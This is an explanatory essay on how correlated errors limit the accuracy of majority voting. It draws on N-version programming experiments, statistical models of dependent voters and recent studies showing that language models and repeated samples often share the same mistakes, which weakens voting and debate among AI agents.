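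Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have had joint failures on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations.

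Contact between the students cannot easily explain this, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults found occurred in two or more programs.

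Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might deliver less than the theory promised. They had studied one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports a milder result from 20 programs, in which fewer than 12% of the 61 faults were positively correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them.

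Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write which fail on *x*. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the probability that both fail is

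mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the programs failed independently, there would be only the first term, so they fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input that can occur is equally difficult. For example, if 40% of programs fail on half of the inputs and 60% fail on the other half, any one program fails half the time, but two programs both fail 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence.

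For very reliable programs, that difference can be enormous. Eckhardt and Lee consider a population of programs in which nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs then reduces failures by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence model predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs instead of the predicted five.

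They also found the same ceiling 27 years before Dietrich and Spiekermann, but expressed it as a failure rate. As more programs vote, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which most programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. They showed that voting beats a single program on average if the share of programs that fail on an input is at least as likely to be ½ − ε as ½ + ε. This condition has the same symmetry as the tendency to competence.

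Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the model to programs developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be difficult. Suppose that programs written by one method fail 40% of the time on half of the inputs and 60% of the time on the other half, while programs written by a second method do the reverse. One program of each kind then fail together on 24% of inputs, compared with 25% if their failures were independent.

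AI has made such experiments easier to run. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's test with 48 AI-written programs and counted 429 joint failures, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting on 224 other programming problems. Votes among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when a single model had written all the programs.

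## How correlated errors limit a majority

Give each vote the value 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average of *n* votes is the share of the group that is right. Each vote has variance p(1 − p). Suppose that every pair of votes has the same correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for votes that are always right or wrong together. The covariance of each pair is then rp(1 − p). The variance of the sum is the total of the *n* variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

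p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of *m* independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With ten votes and *r* = 0.5, the effective number of votes is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. With a hundred votes it is 1.98. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation a group of any size is equivalent to at most two independent votes.

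The effective number describes the spread of an average, and it can't be converted directly into the accuracy of a majority. In the earlier example, 101 voters share one 60% coin toss on half of the questions and toss separately on the rest. Their correlation is 0.5, so their effective number is just under 2. Two independent 60% voters, with a coin to settle ties, are right 60% of the time, but the majority of the 101 is right about 79% of the time.

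The effective number can also make a majority look far more accurate than it is. The invented Model B, which is right 90% of the time on two fifths of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, has a correlation of about 0.21 between its samples. The formula treats 101 of these samples as equivalent to 4.6 independent votes. Five independent voters with Model B's average accuracy of 63% would produce a correct majority 73% of the time, but the majority of Model B's 101 samples is right only 49.4% of the time.

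The reason is that *r* carries too little information. If votes are independent once the question is fixed, two of them are both right with a probability equal to the mean of the squared competence, by the same argument that Eckhardt and Lee used for programs. It follows that

r = (variance of competence across questions) / (p(1 − p)).

So *r* measures how widely competence varies, whereas the accuracy of a large majority depends on how often competence is above one half. Two standard models of dependence rest on different assumptions about how often that happens, so they give different accuracies for a large majority.

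### An opinion leader

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) helped establish a model in which an opinion leader forms a view but does not vote. The leader is right with probability *p*. Each voter independently follows the leader with probability π, and otherwise relies on a private judgement that is also right with probability *p*. For a panel of AI agents, the leader could be a web page that several of them find.

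Suppose a leader is right with probability p, and each voter follows the leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently, with the same probability p of being right. Each voter is then right with probability p + π(1 − p) when the leader is right and (1 − π)p when the leader is wrong. These values differ by π, so the variance of competence is π²p(1 − p) and the correlation between votes is π², as Karge (2026) derives in *Bridging Dependence*. Voters who follow the leader half of the time therefore have a correlation of only 0.25, because both members of a pair follow the leader only a quarter of the time.

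When the leader is right, the majority of a large group is nearly always right too. When the leader is wrong, the majority can still be right if enough voters ignore the leader, which requires (1 − π)p > ½. For voters who are right 80% of the time, this means π must be below 37.5%. The majority's accuracy then tends to 100% as the group grows. If π is above 37.5%, the majority of a large group nearly always agrees with the leader, so its accuracy tends to 80%. The limit is between 80% and 100% only when π is exactly 37.5%.

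*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any number of answers and to voters of unequal competence, including unreliable or malicious ones. If voters' private judgements favour the correct answer over every wrong one by at least Δ on average, accuracy tends to 100% as long as π is below Δ/(1 + Δ), however incompetent the leader is. When Δ is 30 percentage points, the limit on π is about 23%.

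Being below the limit doesn't guarantee that a group of ordinary size is reliable, though. In one of Karge's examples, 100 voters choose among five answers with a lead of 30 points, follow the leader 10% of the time, and have a leader who is right half the time. The theorem guarantees only that the group is right at least 48% of the time. This is a worst-case bound, so the true figure may be much higher.

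### A shared component in every judgement

The one-factor model replaces the leader with something more diffuse. Each voter has a hidden score on each question,

Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

where *W* is common to all the voters and εᵢ belongs to voter *i* alone. All of these are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Each score then has that distribution too, and any two scores have correlation ρ, the latent correlation. A voter is right if its score is at or below a cutoff that the score stays under with probability *p*. In symbols the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*. For *p* = 0.8 the cutoff is 0.84. A high value of *W* pushes everyone towards a mistake at once, like misleading evidence. Credit analysts use the same model for loans that default together in a bad year.

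Now fix *W* at some value *w*. Only the private terms still vary, so the votes are independent, and each voter's competence is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ w) / √(1 − ρ)).

This is above one half exactly when √ρ w is less than Φ⁻¹(p). A huge group is therefore right on those questions and wrong when *W* exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The probability of that is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

which is the error that remains however many voters join. More voters average out the private terms but do nothing to *W*.

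If each voter is right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.6, the majority's error falls toward Φ(−0.84/0.775), or about 14%, as voters are added. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* estimates average values of ρ close to 0.6 for pairs of language models from different families, so this example is realistic. The table compares the majority's error with the error it would have if the voters were independent.

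| Voters, each right 80% of the time | Majority's error, independent | Majority's error, ρ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 13.9% |

The first two additional voters provide about half of the error reduction that voting can achieve here. The error that remains however many voters are added depends strongly on the latent correlation, rising from 0.4% at ρ = 0.1 to 6% at ρ = 0.3 and 19% at ρ = 0.9. This floor also depends on the voters' accuracy, and voting removes a larger share of the errors when voters are more accurate. At ρ = 0.6, an unlimited number of voters who are each right 60% of the time cuts the error only from 40% to 37%, whereas voters who are right 95% of the time can cut it from 5% to 1.7%.

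Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that even the best rule for combining the votes has the same error floor as a majority vote. They assume that voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, that both answers are equally likely to be correct, and that errors do not depend on which answer is correct. Intuitively, even an unlimited number of votes shows only the share of voters on each side, and a 70–30 split could mean that either 70% or 30% of the voters are right. The first is more probable, so the best rule goes with the majority and is wrong whenever the majority is. Getting below the floor requires different voters or information other than votes.

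As ρ tends to 1, the private terms disappear, every voter's score becomes *W*, and all the votes agree. The floor rises to 1 − *p*, the error rate of one voter. This affects every *k*-of-*n* rule as well as majority voting, because a group whose members always agree gives the same verdict whether it requires one approval or all of them. Unanimity loses the most protection. If three judges each wrongly approve a faulty output 20% of the time, all three approve it 0.8% of the time when they are independent, 6.4% of the time at ρ = 0.6, and close to 20% of the time as ρ tends to 1.

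The floor formula uses the latent correlation, not the correlation between the votes. Cutting a continuous score into right and wrong discards information, so the votes correlate less than the scores. For voters who are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a vote correlation of about 0.37. Putting 0.37 into the formula by mistake gives a floor of 8% instead of 14%.

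### The same correlation, different majorities

The table shows four groups whose members are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.37 between any two votes. Groups of the same size therefore have the same effective number of votes, which never exceeds 2.7.

| Source of the correlation | Majority of 3 is right | Limit for a large group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All voters give one shared answer on 37% of questions and judge separately on the rest | 86% | 93% |
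| One-factor model with ρ = 0.6 | 83% | 86% |
| Opinion leader whom each voter follows 61% of the time | 83% | 80% |
| Voters are right 99% of the time on 62% of questions and 49% of the time on the rest | 80% | 62% |

The differences are small with three voters, but with many voters one group is right 93% of the time and another does much worse than any of its members. A developer who knew only the accuracy and the correlation could not tell which of these groups they had. The one-factor floor has the same weakness because it depends on scores following a bell curve. In real groups, nearly everyone may be wrong on more or fewer questions than that curve implies.

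Correlation does set a limit on the damage. Let *v* be the variance of the share of correct votes. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality caps the majority's error at

v / (v + (p − ½)²).

In a large group, *v* is close to rp(1 − p). This is about 0.059 for the groups in the table, so the error cannot exceed about 40%. The last group comes close to that limit, at 38%.

### Good and bad diversity

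The correlation between voters does not by itself determine how accurate their majority is. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 ways the correct answers of three voters can overlap when each voter is right on six of ten questions. The majority is right on nine questions in the best case and four in the worst. Twelve of the 28 cases beat the 64.8% that independent voters would achieve, eleven leave the majority exactly as accurate as one voter, and five make it less accurate.

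The three voters cast 18 correct votes in total, and the majority's accuracy depends on how those votes are spread across the ten questions. A majority needs two correct votes, so a third on the same question doesn't change the result, and neither does a single correct vote that the other two voters overrule. In the best case, nine questions get two correct votes each and one gets none, so the majority is right on nine. In the worst case, four questions get three correct votes each and six get one, so the majority is right on four.

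Researchers who study ensembles accordingly distinguish good diversity from bad diversity. Take the share of voters who dissent from the majority on each question. Where the majority is right, the dissenters are wrong, and outvoting them removes their errors from the result. This is good diversity. Where the majority is wrong, the dissenters are right and the group throws their answers away, which is bad diversity. Averaging over all the questions gives

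majority's error = average individual error − good diversity + bad diversity.

This holds exactly, because on a question where a share *e* of the voters is wrong, the majority's error is *e* − *e* = 0 if the majority is right and *e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 if it is wrong.

The table applies this to five of the 28 cases. The average individual error is 40% in each.

| Questions with 3, 2, 1 and 0 correct votes | Correlation of each pair | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Majority right on |
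| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 9, 0, 1 | −0.25 | 30% | 0% | 9 of 10 |
| 1, 6, 3, 0 | −0.25 | 20% | 10% | 7 of 10 |
| 2, 6, 0, 2 | 0.17 | 20% | 0% | 8 of 10 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 0.17 | 10% | 10% | 6 of 10 |
| 4, 0, 6, 0 | 0.17 | 0% | 20% | 4 of 10 |

In the last three cases, any two voters are both right on four questions, both wrong on two, and split on the other four. No measure that compares voters two at a time can distinguish these groups, although one group's majority is right twice as often as another's. The pairwise figures determine the total amount of dissent, but not how much of it occurs on questions the majority gets right. Measuring that requires questions with known answers and a record of how the whole group voted on each.

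Even for two voters, a correlation is hard to interpret without their accuracies. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and the better model is right on every question the weaker one gets right, the weaker model can't correct any of the better one's errors. Yet the correlation between them is only 0.41, the highest that such unequal accuracies allow. Two models that are each right 75% of the time can have the same correlation, and then each is the only one right on 11% of the questions. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, paired ten language models on science questions and computer-forensics tasks and measured how much a weighted vote improved on the better model of each pair. The raw correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in that improvement. Dividing the correlation by the highest value that the two accuracies allow raised the figure to 67% on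 one of the science benchmarks.

### Negative correlation

Voters whose errors are negatively correlated tend to fail on different questions, so their majority can be more accurate than that of independent voters. In the first case in the table, the effective number of votes is 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, twice the number of voters. But negative correlation doesn't guarantee the best result. The first two cases have the same correlations, yet their majorities' scores differ by two questions. In *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) also found that negative dependence helps but has no simple relationship to accuracy. They found the largest gains when every pair had the same negative dependence.

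It is also hard to obtain. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, call it very unlikely in real classification problems. One reason is that a variance cannot be negative, so 1 + (n − 1)r cannot be either, and the average correlation r cannot fall below −1/(n − 1). The lowest possible average is −0.5 for three voters and −0.01 for 101 voters.

Repeated samples from one language model can't have negatively correlated errors. The samples are independent once the question is fixed, so the correlation between their errors is a variance divided by a positive number, which is never negative. Negative correlation requires voters that tend to err on different questions, like the programs written by two contrasting methods in Littlewood and Miller's model. In that example the correlation was only −0.04.

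### When dependence is harmless

Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a large group still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general theorem that also covers plurality votes, averages and several other rules. For a yes-or-no question, it requires each voter to be right more than half the time by some fixed margin, and the average covariance to shrink to zero as the group grows. These conditions are enough because *v* shrinks with the average covariance, and the cap on the majority's error falls to zero as a result. The result also holds if the average covariance is negative.

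Votes can be strongly dependent and still satisfy this condition if the dependence is local. Suppose 10,000 voters belong to households of ten, and everyone in a household votes the same way. Each vote is perfectly correlated with nine others and independent of the remaining 9,990, so the average correlation is about 0.0009 and the effective number of votes is 1,000. Pivato proves that the condition holds in any social network where people's votes correlate only with those of their direct contacts, provided the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. The condition can also hold after voters talk to each other, if no participant has too much influence.

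The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If voters who are each right 80% of the time follow an opinion leader 30% of the time, the correlation between any two votes is 0.09, however large the group is. But each voter is right 56% of the time when the leader is wrong, so the majority's accuracy still tends to 100% as the group grows.

For small groups, the question is whether correlation makes a majority of a given size better or worse. Kaniovski studied it with a formula that starts from the probabilities for independent votes and adds corrections for pairs, triples and larger sets of voters. According to Karge, the results identify distributions of votes for which the group becomes more accurate and others for which it becomes less so, depending on competence and the pattern of correlation. The case of three equally competent voters is short enough to write out. Let *t* be the average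 product of the three votes' deviations from *p*. The majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³ − 3rp(1 − p)(2p − 1) − 2t.

The first two terms are Condorcet's result for independent voters. If *t* is zero, positive correlation makes the majority less accurate when voters are better than chance and more accurate when they are worse, while negative correlation does the reverse. A nonzero *t* can reverse either effect, or cancel it exactly and leave the majority as accurate as it would be with independent votes. In the three cases above with a correlation of 0.17, the first three terms come to 0.624, so the whole difference between eight, six and four correct answers comes from *t*, which is −0.088, 0.012 and 0.112 respectively.

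Large groups of AI agents are unlikely to meet Ladha's and Pivato's condition, because each new agent usually shares training text, or even weights, with most of the others. A new household, by contrast, adds people who are independent of nearly everyone else. If every pair of voters in a group of 10,000 has a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of votes is 10, compared with 1,000 if the voters live in households of ten that each vote as a block.

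## Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. On Stanford University's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042. Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions.

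For the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong answers each, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the chance rate is 12.7% and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

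Kim and colleagues' rates measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas the correlation *r* of the previous section depends on how often two models are wrong on the same questions. Both matter for a plurality vote, which is most likely to fail when many voters are wrong on the same question and choose the same wrong answer.

The chance rates assume that all wrong answers are equally attractive, but people who write exam questions usually include a tempting one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this with 38 models and ten sets of test questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, pairs still averaged between 0.09 and 0.17, with the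 lower figure for models whose writing had the least in common, judged by how much one model's text helped a compression program to shorten the other's. Some of the excess may come from hard questions, because they estimated how often both models would err from overall error rates alone, which don't show which questions are hard.

### What predicts agreement

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. The first row of the table gives the prediction for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and the other rows show how much each feature adds to that prediction. The résumé column gives correlations between the models' deviations from human ratings.

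| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Same company | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Same architecture | +0.08 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models may be converging even when different companies build them. But mistakes in the answer key could be part of the reason more accurate models share more errors. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" are on questions where the key is wrong, and good models will tend to agree on those. The résumé figures have a similar weakness, because if the person who rated a résumé was too harsh, every model that rated it fairly deviates from that person's rating in the same direction.

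They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picks a model at random and interviews the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Even firms with perfect judgement would turn down many of the same people, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference.

### Different models, and one model asked again

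In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Haifeng Li and Mo Hai measured how often models are wrong on the same cases. They had 28 models approve or reject items whose correctness was known, in four screening tasks. The items were claims to check against evidence, solutions to mathematics problems (half with a planted arithmetic slip), short programs (some altered so that they failed their tests) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Twenty of the models were open-weight (anyone can download their weights) and came from ten families. The other eight, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ran on providers' servers. Each model voted four times on each of 1,557 items, once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7, giving 174,384 votes.

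Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. Unless the models are very accurate, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between their votes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation between votes directly for four small models from different families and also found 0.40. Li and Hai's estimates vary widely around their average, with the middle 90% running from 0.24 to 0.85. Someone assembling a panel could therefore gain a lot by measuring which models differ.

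Knowing which company made each model is a poor substitute for that measurement. In Li and Hai's data, models from the same family were no more correlated than models from different families after accounting for accuracy and task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same for 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The correlations between their average errors were 0.6 to 0.7 after the influence of extreme values was limited. Kim and colleagues did find that company had an effect, but they studied far more models and compared which wrong answers the models chose.

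In Li and Hai's study, three samples from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and voting among them barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. This correlation comes from differences between questions, so repeated samples can still be independent of each other on any given question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* confirms this for numerical estimates. Once a model's average error on each question was subtracted, the correlation between its runs was between −0.01 and 0.03.

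The figure of 1.00 needs some care because it is the highest value possible and many of the estimates hit a limit of the method. Li and Hai also had to leave out models that gave nearly the same verdict on everything. The models replied with a single word, so sampling could change little. When five of them reasoned step by step about 200 factual claims, the correlation between samples of one model fell to 0.80, with a margin of error from 0.60 to 0.98. The correlation between different models that reasoned about claims of this kind was only 0.38.

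### A thousand agents on one base model

Begin and colleagues ran ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on questions with one true answer and one common misconception. The correlation *r* between the copies' errors was about 0.70, so the effective number of votes was 1.4. With 40 copies it was still about 1.5. A thousand copies would do no better, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

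Polling a large population of such agents is therefore mostly a precise way to measure what one model tends to answer. If 990 out of 1,000 agree, the model strongly tends to give that answer, which a few dozen samples would have shown. The agreement is little evidence that the answer is right. When the model is wrong, nearly all the agents are wrong together, including any assigned to check the others.

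The agents may also share their evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) models agents that all read one source. Suppose the source's own error has variance σ², each agent's reading adds an error with variance ν², and the reading errors of any two agents have correlation γ because they share a base model. However many agents read the source, the variance of their average stays above

σ² + γν².

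Separate sources would reduce the first term, but the second would remain unless the agents' reading errors became less alike.

Several researchers have tried to make copies of a model differ by giving them different instructions. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies roles such as sceptic and domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. This raised the effective number of votes from 1.6 to about 2. Spreading the copies across a range of temperatures lowered the correlation almost as much but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Running every copy at a temperature of 1.5 lowered the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. High temperatures make the votes less alike by adding randomness, not information.

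These results come from small models and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found much stronger correlations on TruthfulQA than on mathematics or general reasoning, so copies may be less alike on other tasks.

Assigning roles had mixed effects with a stronger model. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert and had them judge whether a text supported a claim. The correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors was between 0.67 and 0.93 on all six datasets. The skeptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's on two of the datasets, at 0.29 and 0.38. On another, that correlation was 0.98 because the panel rejected nearly every claim.

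Ji then tried seven rewrites of the role instructions on 120 new cases. The panel got 49 of the cases wrong under the original instructions and under every rewrite. The best rewrite solved every case that any other rewrite solved, so a vote among the seven rewrites could not have beaten it. All the agents saw the same evidence, and Ji did not test whether separate searches or different tools would help.

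*DIANOIA* (2026) reports a much better result. Three roles called minimalist, skeptic and explorer attempted 500 short programming problems, and the correlations between their successes ranged from −0.12 to −0.18. Negative correlations are surprising because some problems are presumably harder for all three roles. The result also comes from only one set of problems.

Preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer people prefer, also makes copies of a model more alike. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this stage for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. They describe this as a cause of "monoculture", but the comparison is between copies of a single model, so it doesn't show whether the training makes different companies' models more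 alike.

### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Two models may miss the same questions because those questions are hard for anyone, or because the models share a flaw, such as a false belief picked up from the web. Zinner's working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026) covers 395 models and 27,842 questions, and argues that difficulty explains most of the overlap. The median agreement between models, on a scale that subtracts the agreement their error rates would produce by chance, was 0.498. After adjustment for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018.

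The adjustment uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, and *a* is how strongly ability matters on that question. A computer chooses the values that best fit the models' answers. The researcher then subtracts the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checks whether the remainders are correlated between models.

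This method can hide correlation because it estimates *d* from the same answers whose correlation is in dispute. Suppose a group consists of ten identical copies of one model, so that on every question either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The fit will classify the questions they miss as extremely hard and the rest as extremely easy. Those difficulty estimates account for all the agreement between the copies, so the method would find no excess correlation.

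When hundreds of models answer every question, the average correlation between their remainders must be close to zero, whatever flaws the models share. This is because a standard fit sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers matches the actual number, which makes the remainders on each question add up to about zero. Only the pattern of correlations, with some pairs above zero and others below, can be informative.

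This arithmetic does not fully explain Zinner's result, because only about 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to count. But that small share is also a reason for caution, and others cannot use the published data to repeat the analysis from the original answers. The two medians are also on different scales, so the drop from 0.498 to −0.018 does not measure how much question difficulty explains. A second test in the paper, with ten models and 1,500 new questions, found a small positive correlation of 0.068 between model families after the adjustment.

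Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards from Kim and colleagues' study, which Garg also co-wrote. When they accounted for question difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. They then repeated the calculation for Helm with only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to be similar, but those models appeared to be unrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared, because questions that had looked hard turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models.

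Jo and colleagues got the same result with simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they analysed 40 random forests alone, the forests seemed to make mistakes independently. They detected the similarity only after adding other types of program and 25 artificial respondents that answered at random. So models can be so similar that analysing only their own answers fails to show it.

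A theorem in the same paper shows that data from the models alone can't establish whether they err independently, because any pattern of shared errors is consistent with independent voters if questions can differ in enough ways. The proof assigns each model a probability of success on each question, equal to 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Once those probabilities are fixed, no randomness remains, so the answers are trivially independent. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which differences between questions count as difficulty.

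When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters. These roughly matched who had built the models and which earlier models they came from, but not overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. This pattern is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The Helm models formed no such clusters, and Jo and colleagues could not tell whether those models are independent or so similar that the method fails.

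Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for shared gaps in knowledge among 24 models. If such gaps exist, questions that depend on the same fact should tend to be right or wrong together. Beyond differences in overall skill, the main pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one very small model. The test relies on differences between models, so it would not detect a gap that made all 24 miss the same questions.

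Difficulty can also be measured without using the models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured it by the amount of disagreement among 100 people on each item. Kohli found that shared difficulty would produce an average correlation of 0.06 between nine models' errors, but the actual average was 0.39. This suggests that most of the overlap comes from something else.

But what is hard for people may not be hard for models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared how hard 1,600 summaries were for human and AI judges to grade, and found a correlation of only 0.28. Kohli's method therefore probably counts some real difficulty as shared error. Fitting difficulty to the models' answers errs in the other direction, so the true amount of shared error lies somewhere between the two estimates.

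If people find a question easy but every current model gets it wrong, it is a shared flaw by Kohli's measure and a hard question by Zinner's. The label makes no difference for a panel of only current models, because the majority is wrong either way. It matters to someone who can add a different kind of voter, such as a person or a model with very different training, because that voter could correct a shared flaw but would probably struggle with a question that is hard for everyone.

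## Voting and discussion among AI agents

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which takes a vote among repeated samples from one model. It has become the standard baseline for groups of AI agents. Researchers who propose a more elaborate way to combine agents usually have to show that it beats a plain vote among a similar number of answers, but it often doesn't.

### What a vote adds

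Voting still helps a lot when agents' wrong answers differ from one another. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested small models on seven sets of questions. A single answer from Qwen2.5 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was right on 81% of arithmetic problems, and a vote among five answers was right on 99%. Five independent voters of that accuracy would reach a correct majority only 95% of the time. A plurality can do better, because two agents with the right number outvote three with different wrong numbers. If no two of their wrong answers matched, their vote would be right 99.5% of the time, so the model's result was close to the best case. Across all seven sets, a vote among five answers raised the average accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 62% to 72%.

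For most of the 13 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič studied, voting barely improved accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the average model was right 34.3% of the time with one sample. At least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems. This is the oracle accuracy, which a group reaches only if it can recognise the right answer when it appears. Increasing the number of votes from two to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

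The reason is the high correlation between samples of one model, which ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that, on questions with two possible answers, even unlimited voting cannot change a model's accuracy *p* by more than

2p(1 − p)(1 − r),

where *r* is the correlation. To see why, take a question on which each sample is right with probability *q*. Unlimited voting moves accuracy on that question from *q* to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so the change is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. The larger of the two is at least one half, so the smaller is at most 2q(1 − q). Averaging q(1 − q) over all questions gives p(1 − p)(1 − r), by the earlier formula for *r*. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the bound is 10.6 points at a correlation of 0.78 and 1.4 points at 0.97. The actual gains were much smaller than the bound.

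Eleven of the 13 models gave their answer before explaining it, because the prompt asked them to. Their accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points as the group grew from one agent to 30. The other two reason before answering even when the prompt asks for the answer first, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points. Their samples were also less correlated, at 0.66 compared with 0.81 for the other eleven. A model that writes out a calculation can make a mistake at a different step in each run, whereas one that answers immediately mostly repeats its first guess. This probably also explains why Qwen2.5 7B gained so much from voting in Choi and colleagues' tests and so little here. Raising this model's temperature made its samples less alike, but the extra variety consisted of more kinds of wrong answer, and the vote was no more accurate.

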